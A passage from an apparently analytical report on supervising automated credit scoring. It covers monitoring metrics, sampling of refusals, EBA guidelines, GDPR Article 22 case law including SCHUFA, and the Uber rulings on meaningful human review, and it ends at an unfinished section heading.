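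Reviewing invented applications takes staff time, and the lender also has to make sure that no test file leads to a real loan, a search at a credit reference agency or a telephone call to a stranger. Staff may resent secret tests, particularly if the lender uses them for discipline. The lender could tell reviewers that test files exist without saying which files they are, and use the first results to improve working conditions and training.

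Planted cases measure only whether reviewers catch errors someone thought to plant. An underwriter might spot every wrong date of birth and still be poor at judging whether a new business will succeed. To measure that judgement, the lender needs repayment records, for example from the test described earlier, in which it lends to applicants just below the cut-off whatever the underwriters decide.

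Small samples are another limitation. If a reviewer catches half of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could easily be from about 36 to 64 per cent. Two hundred errors would narrow the range to 43 to 57 per cent, but a single underwriter might need years to work through that many without noticing the pattern. Most lenders will therefore learn more about their review process as a whole than about individual reviewers.

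## Supervising the system instead of each decision

A lender that automates its decisions can still put a person in charge of the system. This supervisor, described as "on the loop", watches results across thousands of applications instead of reading individual files.

In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* reports that AI mostly supported human decisions, but that banks often automated small retail loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked, which is neither review nor supervision. The banks described their own practices, and the ECB did not assess them. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn against generalising from such a small sample.

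### What the supervisor watches

Suppose an online lender receives 50,000 applications a month, approves 30,000 and refuses 20,000. As in the earlier examples, it gains €300 on each loan that is repaid and loses €2,700 on each default, so it breaks even at a default probability of 10 per cent. The table shows what its supervisor might monitor.

| Figure | What a change could mean | When it becomes useful |
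|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A broken data feed, a faulty rule or different applicants | Within hours or days |
| Scores of new applicants | Different people are applying | Within weeks |
| Overrides and their reasons | A rule does not suit some cases | After about a month |
| Missed first payments | Fraud, or loans that people cannot afford | After one to three months |
| Approval rates by group | Unequal treatment, or a change in who applies | After a few months, longer for small groups |
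| Default rates by score range | The model's probabilities are out of date | After about a year |

The figures available soonest mainly reveal technical faults. If a credit reference agency's feed starts returning empty fields one morning, and the system treats an empty field as "no arrears", the approval rate might jump from 60 to 85 per cent by lunchtime. A supervisor who relied on default rates would not discover the fault until a year later.

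The approval rate can change even when the system does not. Suppose the lender approves 40 per cent of applicants with short credit histories and 65 per cent of those with long ones. If the share of applicants with short histories rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall approval rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, although the system treats both groups as before. The supervisor should still check how well the model predicts for applicants with short histories, because its training data may have come mostly from people with long ones.

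Lenders often measure such shifts with the population stability index. For each score band, they calculate

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and add up the results. If the shares of applicants with low, middle and high scores move from 20, 30 and 50 per cent to 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change. But a lender that approves only the top band would now be approving a fifth fewer applicants.

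Comparing approval rates between groups requires waiting until enough people have applied. With 200 applicants from a group and an approval rate near 50 per cent, chance alone can move the rate by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

### What the European Banking Authority expects

The main European text on this work is the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), which is still in force. It comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common standards for banks and their supervisors. The EBA's *Explanatory note on Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) gives the guidelines' aims as high-quality lending and fair treatment of consumers.

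Banks may automate credit decisions under the guidelines, but they must decide in advance which ones. Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Policy*, an entry in an online reference work, reproduces the relevant provisions. A bank's policy should identify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. For example, it might allow them for existing customers who borrow up to €5,000, but not for mortgages. The policy should also set out how staff approve and escalate overrides, and what records they keep for sampling and audit.

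Once a model is in use, the bank should back-test it by comparing its past predictions with what borrowers did. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* lists this requirement alongside quantitative limits within the decision process and procedures for detecting bias. Under Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, the bank should monitor the model's performance continuously and act promptly if it worsens. None of these provisions sets an interval or a threshold, so the bank has to choose its own.

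The guidelines also separate supervision from sales. According to Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Management*, the risk management function should be independent of the units that originate loans. A sales manager whose bonus depends on lending volume would have a reason to leave a lax model running. Singh and colleagues suggest that banks may need to further develop their second line of defence, the risk and compliance staff who check the business, and their third, the internal auditors who check the whole bank.

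Banks should also document how they monitor the effect of automated decisions on the quality of their loan portfolio. This does little for people who were wrongly refused, because a portfolio contains only the loans the bank made. The requirement to keep the analysis and documents behind each refusal helps them more, because a supervisor needs those records to check a sample of refusals.

Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that the EBA saw no immediate need to revise its guidelines in response to the AI Act.

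### What override reports reveal

An override report should count high-side and low-side overrides separately, and break them down by reason, reviewer and group of applicants. Suppose underwriters approve 400 applicants whom the model would have refused, and 32 of them default. The supervisor should compare this 8 per cent default rate with the break-even rate of 10 per cent, because the lender would otherwise have refused these applicants. At 8 per cent, the loans earn an average of €60 each, or €24,000 in total, even though they default at perhaps twice the rate of automatic approvals. The supervisor cannot make the same calculation for high-side overrides, because applicants who are refused leave no repayment record.

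The reasons for overrides are often more useful than the totals. If 30 overrides in a month concern applicants on parental leave, the income rule probably does not suit them. The supervisor can then send all such applications to underwriters, including those the system has been refusing automatically.

The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off, which is a reason to limit them. A limit works better if reaching it prompts an investigation than if it bans further overrides. If underwriters may override only 5 per cent of decisions and reach that limit on the 20th of the month, a ban would force them to refuse the next applicant who brings good evidence.

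These reports cover only the files that a person reads, so they include an automatic refusal only if the applicant objects. If 50 of the 20,000 refused applicants contest the decision and the lender reverses 20 refusals, the 40 per cent reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals. People with a strong case are more likely to object, and others may not know that the lender made a mistake.

### Checking a random sample of refusals

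To learn about the other refusals, the supervisor can pick some at random and ask an underwriter to investigate them. A refusal counts as an error here if the underwriter can establish a mistake, such as a misapplied rule or another person's court judgment attributed to the applicant, regardless of whether the applicant would have repaid.

Suppose the underwriter investigates 300 refusals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. The supervisor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

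Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the limit to 0.5 per cent would require reviewing 600 files without finding an error. At 20 minutes a file, the work would increase from 100 to 200 hours.

One per cent of 20,000 refusals is 200, so there could be almost 200 wrongful refusals a month even if the underwriter finds no errors in the 300 files. One error would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

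The calculation also assumes that the underwriter notices every error, which the lender can check by planting cases with known errors. If the underwriter catches only half of these, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the true error rate is below about 2 per cent.

TechDispatch (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions), points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect. A lender could investigate the sampled refusals before sending them out, which would delay them slightly. To help applicants outside the sample, the lender also has to search its records for other refusals with the same fault and reopen those cases.

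### Errors confined to a small group

Suppose the lender's software cannot match double-barrelled surnames to credit reports, so it treats these applicants as having no credit history and refuses all of them. These refusals number 40 a month, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The supervisor's statement that fewer than 1 per cent of refusals are wrong may be true, even though the error rate in this group is 100 per cent.

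A random sample of 300 would contain none of these 40 people about 55 per cent of the time. If it contained one, the supervisor could easily mistake the case for an isolated slip.

In a stratified sample, the supervisor divides refusals into groups and draws some from each. The supervisor would find the fault by reading a single file from the surname group. Even if the software wrongly refused only half of that group, a sample of five would include at least one error about 98 per cent of the time.

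However, spreading the same number of checks over several groups gives weaker assurance about each. If the supervisor draws 60 refusals from each of five groups and finds no errors, the upper limit on each group's error rate is about 5 per cent. Reducing that limit to 1 per cent for every group would take 1,500 files in total.

To estimate the overall error rate from a stratified sample, the supervisor has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Three errors in 60 files is 5 per cent, but if that group accounts for 2 per cent of refusals, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

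The supervisor also has to choose the groups without knowing where the faults are, and few people would think to choose applicants with double-barrelled surnames. Sensible groups to start with include cases refused for the same reason, applicants with thin files and cases affected by a recent rule change. TechDispatch recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is less confident. The lender should still draw part of the sample at random from all refusals, to have some chance of finding a fault nobody suspected.

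### Finding out who would have repaid

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve, which is known as the selective labels problem. Repayment records will therefore reveal a cut-off that is too lenient, but will not directly reveal one that is too strict. To detect that, the supervisor needs other evidence about the people the lender refused.

One option is for a supervisor to have an underwriter reassess a sample of refusals by hand, without seeing the model's score. If the underwriter would have approved 60 of 300, the supervisor knows which files to look at, but has only the underwriter's opinion about who would have repaid. That opinion may well be wrong, since the underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' study chose less profitable loans than the machine did. The underwriter's disagreement is more convincing when they can point to a fact the model lacked, such as a new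 job with a higher salary.

Granting a few marginal loans at random lets the lender see whether applicants it would normally decline repay. It could take applicants with an estimated default probability of 11 per cent, just beyond the cut-off, exclude anyone who fails the fraud or affordability checks, and approve 500 of the rest at random. The expected loss is €30 a loan, or €15,000 in total. For applicants with a default probability of 30 per cent, the expected loss would be €600 a loan, so the test is much cheaper near the cut-off.

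If 25 of the 500 borrowers default, the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent, and the lender has been refusing profitable customers. If 55 default, as the model predicted, the true rate is probably between about 8 and 14 per cent. That range includes the break-even rate, so the lender still would not know whether its cut-off was too strict. Narrowing the range to one percentage point either way would take about 3,800 loans, with an expected loss of €114,000.

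A small test can therefore detect a badly misplaced cut-off but not a slightly misplaced one. It also provides no information about applicants much further from the cut-off. Borrowers who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

### Changing the rules and suspending the model

If default rates rise but the model still ranks borrowers correctly, the supervisor can move the cut-off. If the model has become unreliable for one type of applicant, it makes more sense to widen the referral band for them, provided underwriters have time and can obtain the missing information. To fix the surname fault, the lender would have to correct the software, and send the affected applicants to an underwriter in the meantime. Suspension is for times when nobody can trust the model's output, such as the morning when the data feed returned empty fields.

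The lender should agree the conditions in advance, because suspending a model costs business and the supervisor will be under pressure to wait. The example lender might adopt these rules:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Approval rate moves by more than 15 points in a day | Suspend automatic decisions until someone has checked the data |
| Credit report is missing from an unusual number of files | Refer those applications to underwriters |
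| Two sampled refusals contain the same error | Refer similar applications and reopen earlier refusals |
| Default rate in an approved score range exceeds 10 per cent | Reconsider the cut-off within a month |

Too many triggers would produce frequent false alarms. If the lender tracks 20 independent figures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its threshold through random variation in a given month, at least one will do so in about 64 per cent of months. Most triggers should therefore start an investigation. It is better to reserve automatic suspension for faults that do more damage with every hour.

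Suspending a model also leaves applications waiting. Ten underwriters who each read three files an hour for 160 hours a month could decide 4,800 of the lender's 50,000 applications. The lender could use an older scorecard for the rest, or stop accepting new applications.

The ECB reports in its findings on credit scoring and fraud detection that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. Most banks in the workshops used AI alongside older models, which could serve as a fallback if the banks kept them up to date. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment. This makes supervision easier, because a sudden change in results must come from the data, the applicants or a change somebody made.

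### Patterns and individual facts

Suppose 200 of the lender's 20,000 monthly refusals are mistaken. Of these, 150 come from the same software fault and 50 involve unrelated personal circumstances. Reviewing every refusal for 20 minutes would take about 6,700 hours a month. Reviewers who caught half of the errors would correct 100 of them, and face another 200 the following month. A supervisor who found the software fault by spending 100 hours reviewing a sample could stop those 150 errors from recurring, but the other 50 people would still be refused.

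Reviewers can miss a shared fault even when they correct its effects. Each might fix one applicant's missing credit report without realising that colleagues were doing the same. A supervisor looking at the whole system, by contrast, can miss unusual individual cases. HIIG's *Praxisbericht Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), a practice report in German, concludes that automated recommendations cannot adequately represent some special cases, so human intervention remains essential. For example, a table of default rates would not show that the applicant in the first section had high card balances because of building work.

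The supervisor can use the reasons reviewers record to choose which refusals to sample, and reviewers can use the supervisor's findings to learn which mistakes to look for. But a decision in which no reviewer takes part is still solely automated, however closely the supervisor watches the system.

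## When a credit decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the credit applicant or affects them in a similarly significant way.

### What the three conditions mean

The GDPR does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union read the term broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". Refusing a loan is a decision in this sense, and calculating the probability that someone will repay can be one too.

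Automated processing includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability or economic situation. Credit scoring is a form of profiling.

Legal effects change a person's rights or duties, as when a bank cancels an existing overdraft. Refusing a new loan does not change the applicant's rights, so the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) considers a refusal under the heading of similarly significant effects in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). The Court of Justice did not need to choose between the two kinds of effect, because it found that a poor score affects a loan applicant significantly "at the very least".

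Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, which a lender can breach even if the applicant never invokes the article. The wording could also be read as only a right to object, which would let a lender decide automatically until an applicant objected. If a lender automatically refuses 20,000 applicants a month and 50 of them object, a right to object would require it to justify automation in 50 cases, while the prohibition requires a lawful basis for all 20,000. That basis must be one of three exceptions: contractual necessity, authorisation by law, or the applicant's explicit consent.

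### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA case

In July 2018 a woman known in the case as OQ applied for €5,000 from EasyCredit, a loan service of the German lender TeamBank. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press account of the later German ruling, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record that she had missed any payments.

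OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers decided whether to enter contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

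The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. SCHUFA's defence was plausible, since it did not lend money and could not have approved the loan, but the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient.

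"Draws strongly" means more than taking the score into account. The Court described the score as playing a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The judgment's German text, the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively", as quoted by the regional court in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* summarises the test as whether automated information "significantly influences" a decision, which is a lower threshold than the judgment sets.

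The Court treated the processing as solely automated because a computer at the agency calculated the score, regardless of what the bank's staff did afterwards. The staff's conduct mattered only in showing how strongly the score affected the applicant. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that companies had assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. After the ruling, the score may fall under the article even if a person takes that step. Noguera also writes that a bank employee refused OQ's loan, but the judgment contains no such finding.

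### The gap in protection

The Court based this reading mainly on the right to an explanation. A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank, which might have to, would generally not have it. The Court also saw a risk that an agency could determine the outcome but avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory.

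In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that a score's status now depends on how the recipient uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends a score of 86 to two banks on the same day. One automatically refuses everyone below 90, while at the other an underwriter weighs the score against payslips and savings. The score is a decision at the first bank but not at the second. Yet the agency must inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score.

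This objection is weaker when the agency builds a score for a particular lender. SCHUFA had a special scorecard for TeamBank and could have asked how the bank used it. The objection is stronger for general scores, which agencies also sell to landlords and telephone companies. Genicot suggests treating every agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

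OLG Nürnberg raised a different concern about extending agencies' responsibility too far. Lenders must comply with Article 22 themselves, so applicants have some protection even when the agency's score is not a decision. The agency can normally trust its customers to obey the law, particularly as SCHUFA's contracts forbid them to rely exclusively on the score.

But a lender that has to comply still does not have the agency's formula, so the gap in explanations remains unless the agency supplies reasons with the score. Reconsidering a refusal is different, because only the lender can grant the loan. A person at SCHUFA could correct a false entry and recalculate the score, but would not normally see the applicant's payslips. LG Bayreuth found that people could dispute their input data with SCHUFA, but that SCHUFA had no procedure for human intervention in the scoring itself.

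The gap is therefore a good reason to make agencies explain their scores, and a weaker reason to say that they decide on loans. A legislature could have required the explanation directly, as in the United States, but the Court had to apply a regulation that gives a right to an explanation only when there is an automated decision.

### Proving that the score decided the case

The Court of Justice left the facts of OQ's case to the Wiesbaden court, which ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025. TeamBank confirmed that it requested the special SCHUFA score for every application, but said it also considered income, debts and other information. According to PPC Land, the court found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, even if other factors affected the refusal. It reasoned that a lender commissions a special score because standard scores do not predict its borrowers'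 behaviour well enough, so the special score must carry substantial weight.

This reasoning shows that TeamBank valued the score, but a bank that values a score highly could still approve someone with a poor one because they have a large income. The finding that low scores almost always led to refusal is more direct evidence that its decisions depended on the score.

SCHUFA must now tell OQ which data it used, rank them by influence and explain how changes to them would have altered her score. It does not have to disclose its formulas. The data protection authority must enforce this disclosure but can choose how. The court gave permission to appeal.

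#### The German civil courts

Other people have sued SCHUFA in the civil courts, where judges disagree about what a claimant has to prove. One claimant in Bayreuth had applied to several banks for consumer loans, typically of €2,500 to €3,000, and they all refused her. LG Bayreuth went through the list of SCHUFA's reports with her and excluded those without a score. Where a bank had received a score and refused her, the court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise. Banks pay for these scores, and the court thought it would be highly unusual for a mass lender to review a bad one individually before refusing. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how the banks had decided, and the court awarded her €3,000 in damages.

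PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the Leipzig regional court took an even broader approach in May 2024, ruling that an abstract risk of lenders relying on the score was enough. Regional courts in Bamberg and Bremen also found against SCHUFA, and each awarded €1,000. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen claimant had been unable to rent a home or get insurance.

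The higher regional courts have been less willing to infer that a score was decisive. OLG Nürnberg requires the claimant to prove that it was, because the agency knows no more about a bank's decision than the applicant does. The claimant in that case had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, all of which SCHUFA had reported to the two banks he complained about. The court could not establish that SCHUFA had also sent either bank a score, and the defaults alone could have led them to refuse.

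OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) uses similar reasoning in a case about a rented home. The claimant could only suspect that they had been refused the tenancy because of a poor score, and a landlord might have preferred someone who offered more rent. One passage requires harm that arises without any independent decision by a third party. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, which covers scores that third parties use, but the court also applied the determining-role test. Both appeal courts issued preliminary orders announcing that they intended to dismiss the appeals, so neither document is a final judgment.

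The Nuremberg court's caution about cause and effect is reasonable. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 95. If the bank would have refused 90 of those anyway because of unpaid debts on file, the score was decisive for only five, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to identify them.

But the claimant's burden can be impossible to meet, because those five people cannot see the bank's rules. The agency may not know the rules either, but it has a contract with the bank and can ask. The Bayreuth presumption therefore puts the burden on the agency, which is better placed to find out, and lets it avoid liability if it can show that unpaid debts explained the refusal.

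#### The Austrian courts and the Court of Justice

Austria's highest administrative court has ruled that the mere possibility of an automated decision is not enough. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company requested a man's credit score in 2019. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers pay by instalments or on invoice. A lower court upheld an order for the credit agency to explain its scoring, without establishing whether any particular decision had been made about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling in June 2026.

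In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting a complainant's scores for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled on what an agency must explain. The case began when a company refused a woman a ten-euro contract. According to heise's news report *ECJ*, it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, without disclosing the whole algorithm. The ruling does not settle how much influence makes a score decisive. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report another Austrian request for a ruling on automatic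 scoring under Article 22.

### German legislation and SCHUFA's response

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act sets conditions for using scores in decisions about contracts. SCHUFA could rely on the section if it validly authorised automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, partly because the section regulates only the use of a score, not its calculation. The Court of Justice left the question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22 without a valid legal basis.

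LG Bayreuth held that section 31 was not a valid basis. OLG Nürnberg did not decide the point, but found it odd to separate calculation from use, because a score that nobody uses cannot harm anyone. The previous German parliament considered a new section 37a to replace the disputed basis, but its term ended before a vote. PayTechLaw later reported that work on the proposal had resumed. At EU level, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in November 2025.

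SCHUFA has also changed its score. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA announced in April 2025 that it would replace more than 250 possible factors with 12 published criteria, each worth a stated number of points, so that people could calculate their own score. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* reports that SCHUFA launched a free online account alongside the new score and shortened the time it keeps negative data.

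These changes make errors easier to find, but Article 22 still covers the score. A computer still calculates it, and a lender that refuses everyone below a certain number of points still draws strongly on it.

### Hard cases

A credit reference agency and a lender can each make an automated decision about the same application, and the table separates these decisions. Where a case in the table involves a score, the score is assumed to come from the agency.

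| Case | Is the agency's score a decision? | Is the lender's decision solely automated? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refuses an applicant outside the referral band | Yes, if the score determines the refusal | Yes | Settled |
| Policy rule refuses before any scoring | No | Yes | Follows from the wording |
| System approves at a worse price or lower limit | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Open |
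| Score is one input of several | Depends on its weight | Yes, if no person takes part | Disputed for the agency |
| Employee always follows the score | Yes | Depends on the employee's review | Settled in principle for the agency, but proof is disputed |

**Refusals outside the referral band.** The credit union in the first section refers scores between 551 and 625 to an underwriter, so an applicant who scores 540 gets a solely automated refusal. This matches the example in the GDPR's preamble, even though an underwriter would have read the file if the score had been 560. If the lender calculates the score itself, there is no separate agency decision and the lender is fully responsible.

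**Refusals before scoring.** Article 22 is mainly about profiling, but it covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that other kinds count too. It would therefore cover a rule that refuses all bankrupt applicants, even though the rule doesn't predict anything. A manager wrote the rule, but the refusal is still automated because nobody considers whether to apply it to each applicant. If the credit agency supplied only the bankruptcy record, the lender alone made the automated decision. OLG Nürnberg likewise held that passing on raw data is not an automated evaluation.

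When an applicant is offered credit on worse terms, the Court of Justice has not said how large the price difference must be to count as significant. Someone who borrows €10,000 over five years pays about €1,600 in interest at an annual rate of 6 per cent, about €1,740 at 6.5 per cent and about €3,960 at 14 per cent. It would be strange to treat an extra €140 and an extra €2,360 alike.

OLG Nürnberg would exclude price differences from Article 22 altogether. Following several legal commentaries, the court asks whether the contract matters to how a person lives and whether they could get the service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. An applicant who was offered the loan at 14 per cent would fail this test. But the court's remarks on prices did not decide the case, which concerned matters such as a public transport subscription available in prepaid form, and Article 22 contains no exemption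 for prices.

One can also argue that worse terms have legal effects, because a borrower who accepts the offer must pay the higher rate. A counterargument is that the borrower's own acceptance creates the obligation. A lower limit is sometimes easier to classify. If someone asks for €10,000 to replace a broken heating system and the computer offers €2,000, the lender has refused most of the loan, even if it records an approval.

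A score can decide a case even when it is one of several inputs. A lender might check income, existing debts and the agency's score, but refuse everyone with a score below 90. That lender would refuse an applicant with an excellent income and a score of 86 solely because of the score. PayTechLaw warns lenders that Article 22 may apply if they use a score as a knock-out criterion in this way.

Other lenders add up points. Suppose an applicant needs 100 points and has 85. If the best possible agency score would add only five more, the score did not cause the refusal. If the applicant had 99 points, a slightly better score would have changed the outcome, but so would a slightly higher income. Asking whether a different score would have changed the result helps in clear cases, but near the cut-off it makes almost every input look decisive. In close cases, a court would also have to consider how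 much weight the lender generally gives the score.

If a computer combines the score with income and debts and then refuses credit, the lender has still made a solely automated decision, because no person took part in it. TeamBank's argument that it considered other factors could therefore have reduced SCHUFA's responsibility without reducing TeamBank's own.

When an employee refuses every applicant with a low score because of that score, the agency's score plays a determining role, even if the employee signs each refusal. Whether the lender's refusal is also solely automated depends on how the employee reviews the application. OLG Nürnberg says that formal involvement is not enough, and that the employee must take responsibility for the substance of the decision with the necessary information and competence. But it also accepts a review limited to picking out implausible results, so an employee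 might meet its standard while confirming almost every result.

A careful employee may agree with the score every time, so constant agreement alone does not show that credit decisions are solely automated. To show that its staff make the decisions, a lender would need records of what they examined and why they refused applications.

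## What counts as meaningful human involvement

A lender's refusal is solely automated unless a person took a real part in it, but the GDPR doesn't say how large that part must be. The usual test comes from the WP251 guidelines. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, published a draft in 2017, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the final version in 2018.

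### The European guidelines

Under the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines, this data included anything the person affected had added, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

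The guidelines give the example of a system that in effect only makes a recommendation. If a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. This describes an underwriter who reads the file and asks about high card balances before deciding.

The test for meaningful involvement does not require the person to improve the decision. In Jansen and colleagues' car-loan experiment, the underwriters chose less profitable loans than the machine did, but they clearly made the decisions.

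TechDispatch, the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 report, instead calls oversight meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. The car-loan underwriters' involvement would not meet its definition of meaningful. The report offers no legal interpretation, so a lender should not treat its definitions as the test under Article 22.

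It is more useful as a guide to what a reviewer needs. It lists four conditions for effective oversight, following Sterz et al. (2024): a way to override the system, the information needed to evaluate its output, real freedom to disagree, and "fitting intentions", meaning the reviewer is trying to protect the people affected.

Reviewers' intentions can affect what they do, although the legal test does not mention them. TechDispatch describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them. An underwriter with similar targets might have the necessary authority and information but never use them.

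TechDispatch also recommends a presumption of automation where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then design its oversight as if the system were deciding alone. This is a sensible precaution for lenders, but it does not make every recommendation a solely automated decision.

### Why Uber's fraud reviews failed

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The most useful one for lenders concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

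BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Uber said that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the team worked in Kraków and, by Uber's account, investigated every case manually.

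On paper, this comes close to the WP251 test. But Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. The messages closing their accounts did not say what the drivers had done. WageIndicator also reports a lack of examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

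The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers). It therefore treated the three closures as solely automated.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really been involved.

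In 2021, the district court accepted that people had reviewed the account closures. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of the review, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in their commentary on the first judgments. On appeal, Uber needed evidence of what its staff had done in each case, not just a description of the procedure.

The Ola judgment contains less about how people review decisions. According to a separate entry in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers wanted information about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The court repeated that human monitoring must be more than a token act and ordered Ola to give the drivers access to their data.

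All three cases were about access to information. Metikoš (2023) points out that scholars disagree about whether the right to an explanation covers all automated decisions or only those covered by Article 22. If it covers only Article 22 decisions, a company that shows meaningful human involvement also avoids having to explain its system under that right.

#### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over its account closures. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French authority, CNIL, says the fine covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent closures for low customer ratings. Uber argued that a person had always reviewed permanent closures, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

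The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in the decisions it penalised, so the fine is little help in determining how thorough a review must be. But the case shows that a temporary measure can count as a separate decision. If a lender automatically blocks a credit card and reviews the block a week later, the block could itself count as a decision made without human involvement.

### What carries over to lending

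A lender could easily make Uber's mistake. A policy telling underwriters to consider every relevant fact does not show that anyone did so when refusing a particular applicant. Having two reviewers did not help Uber either. If both only confirm the software's output, neither considers the facts.

The interview is harder to apply to credit. Deciding whether a driver committed fraud may require an explanation only the driver can give, whereas an underwriter can often check an applicant's income from payslips. BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to give their views before the decision. That goes further than the court, which treated the fourth driver's interview as evidence of human involvement. An underwriter who carefully reads a complete file could be meaningfully involved without telephoning the applicant.

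If the refusal depends on something the file cannot explain, such as a sudden rise in card balances, it is harder to argue that an underwriter who did not ask about it considered all the relevant data.

The drivers also lost existing contracts and income, while a refused applicant usually loses only the chance of a loan. This difference affects whether the decision is significant enough for Article 22, but not whether a person took part in it.

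A credit reference agency's score may be a separate automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, even if the lender carries out a careful review.

### The British and Californian definitions

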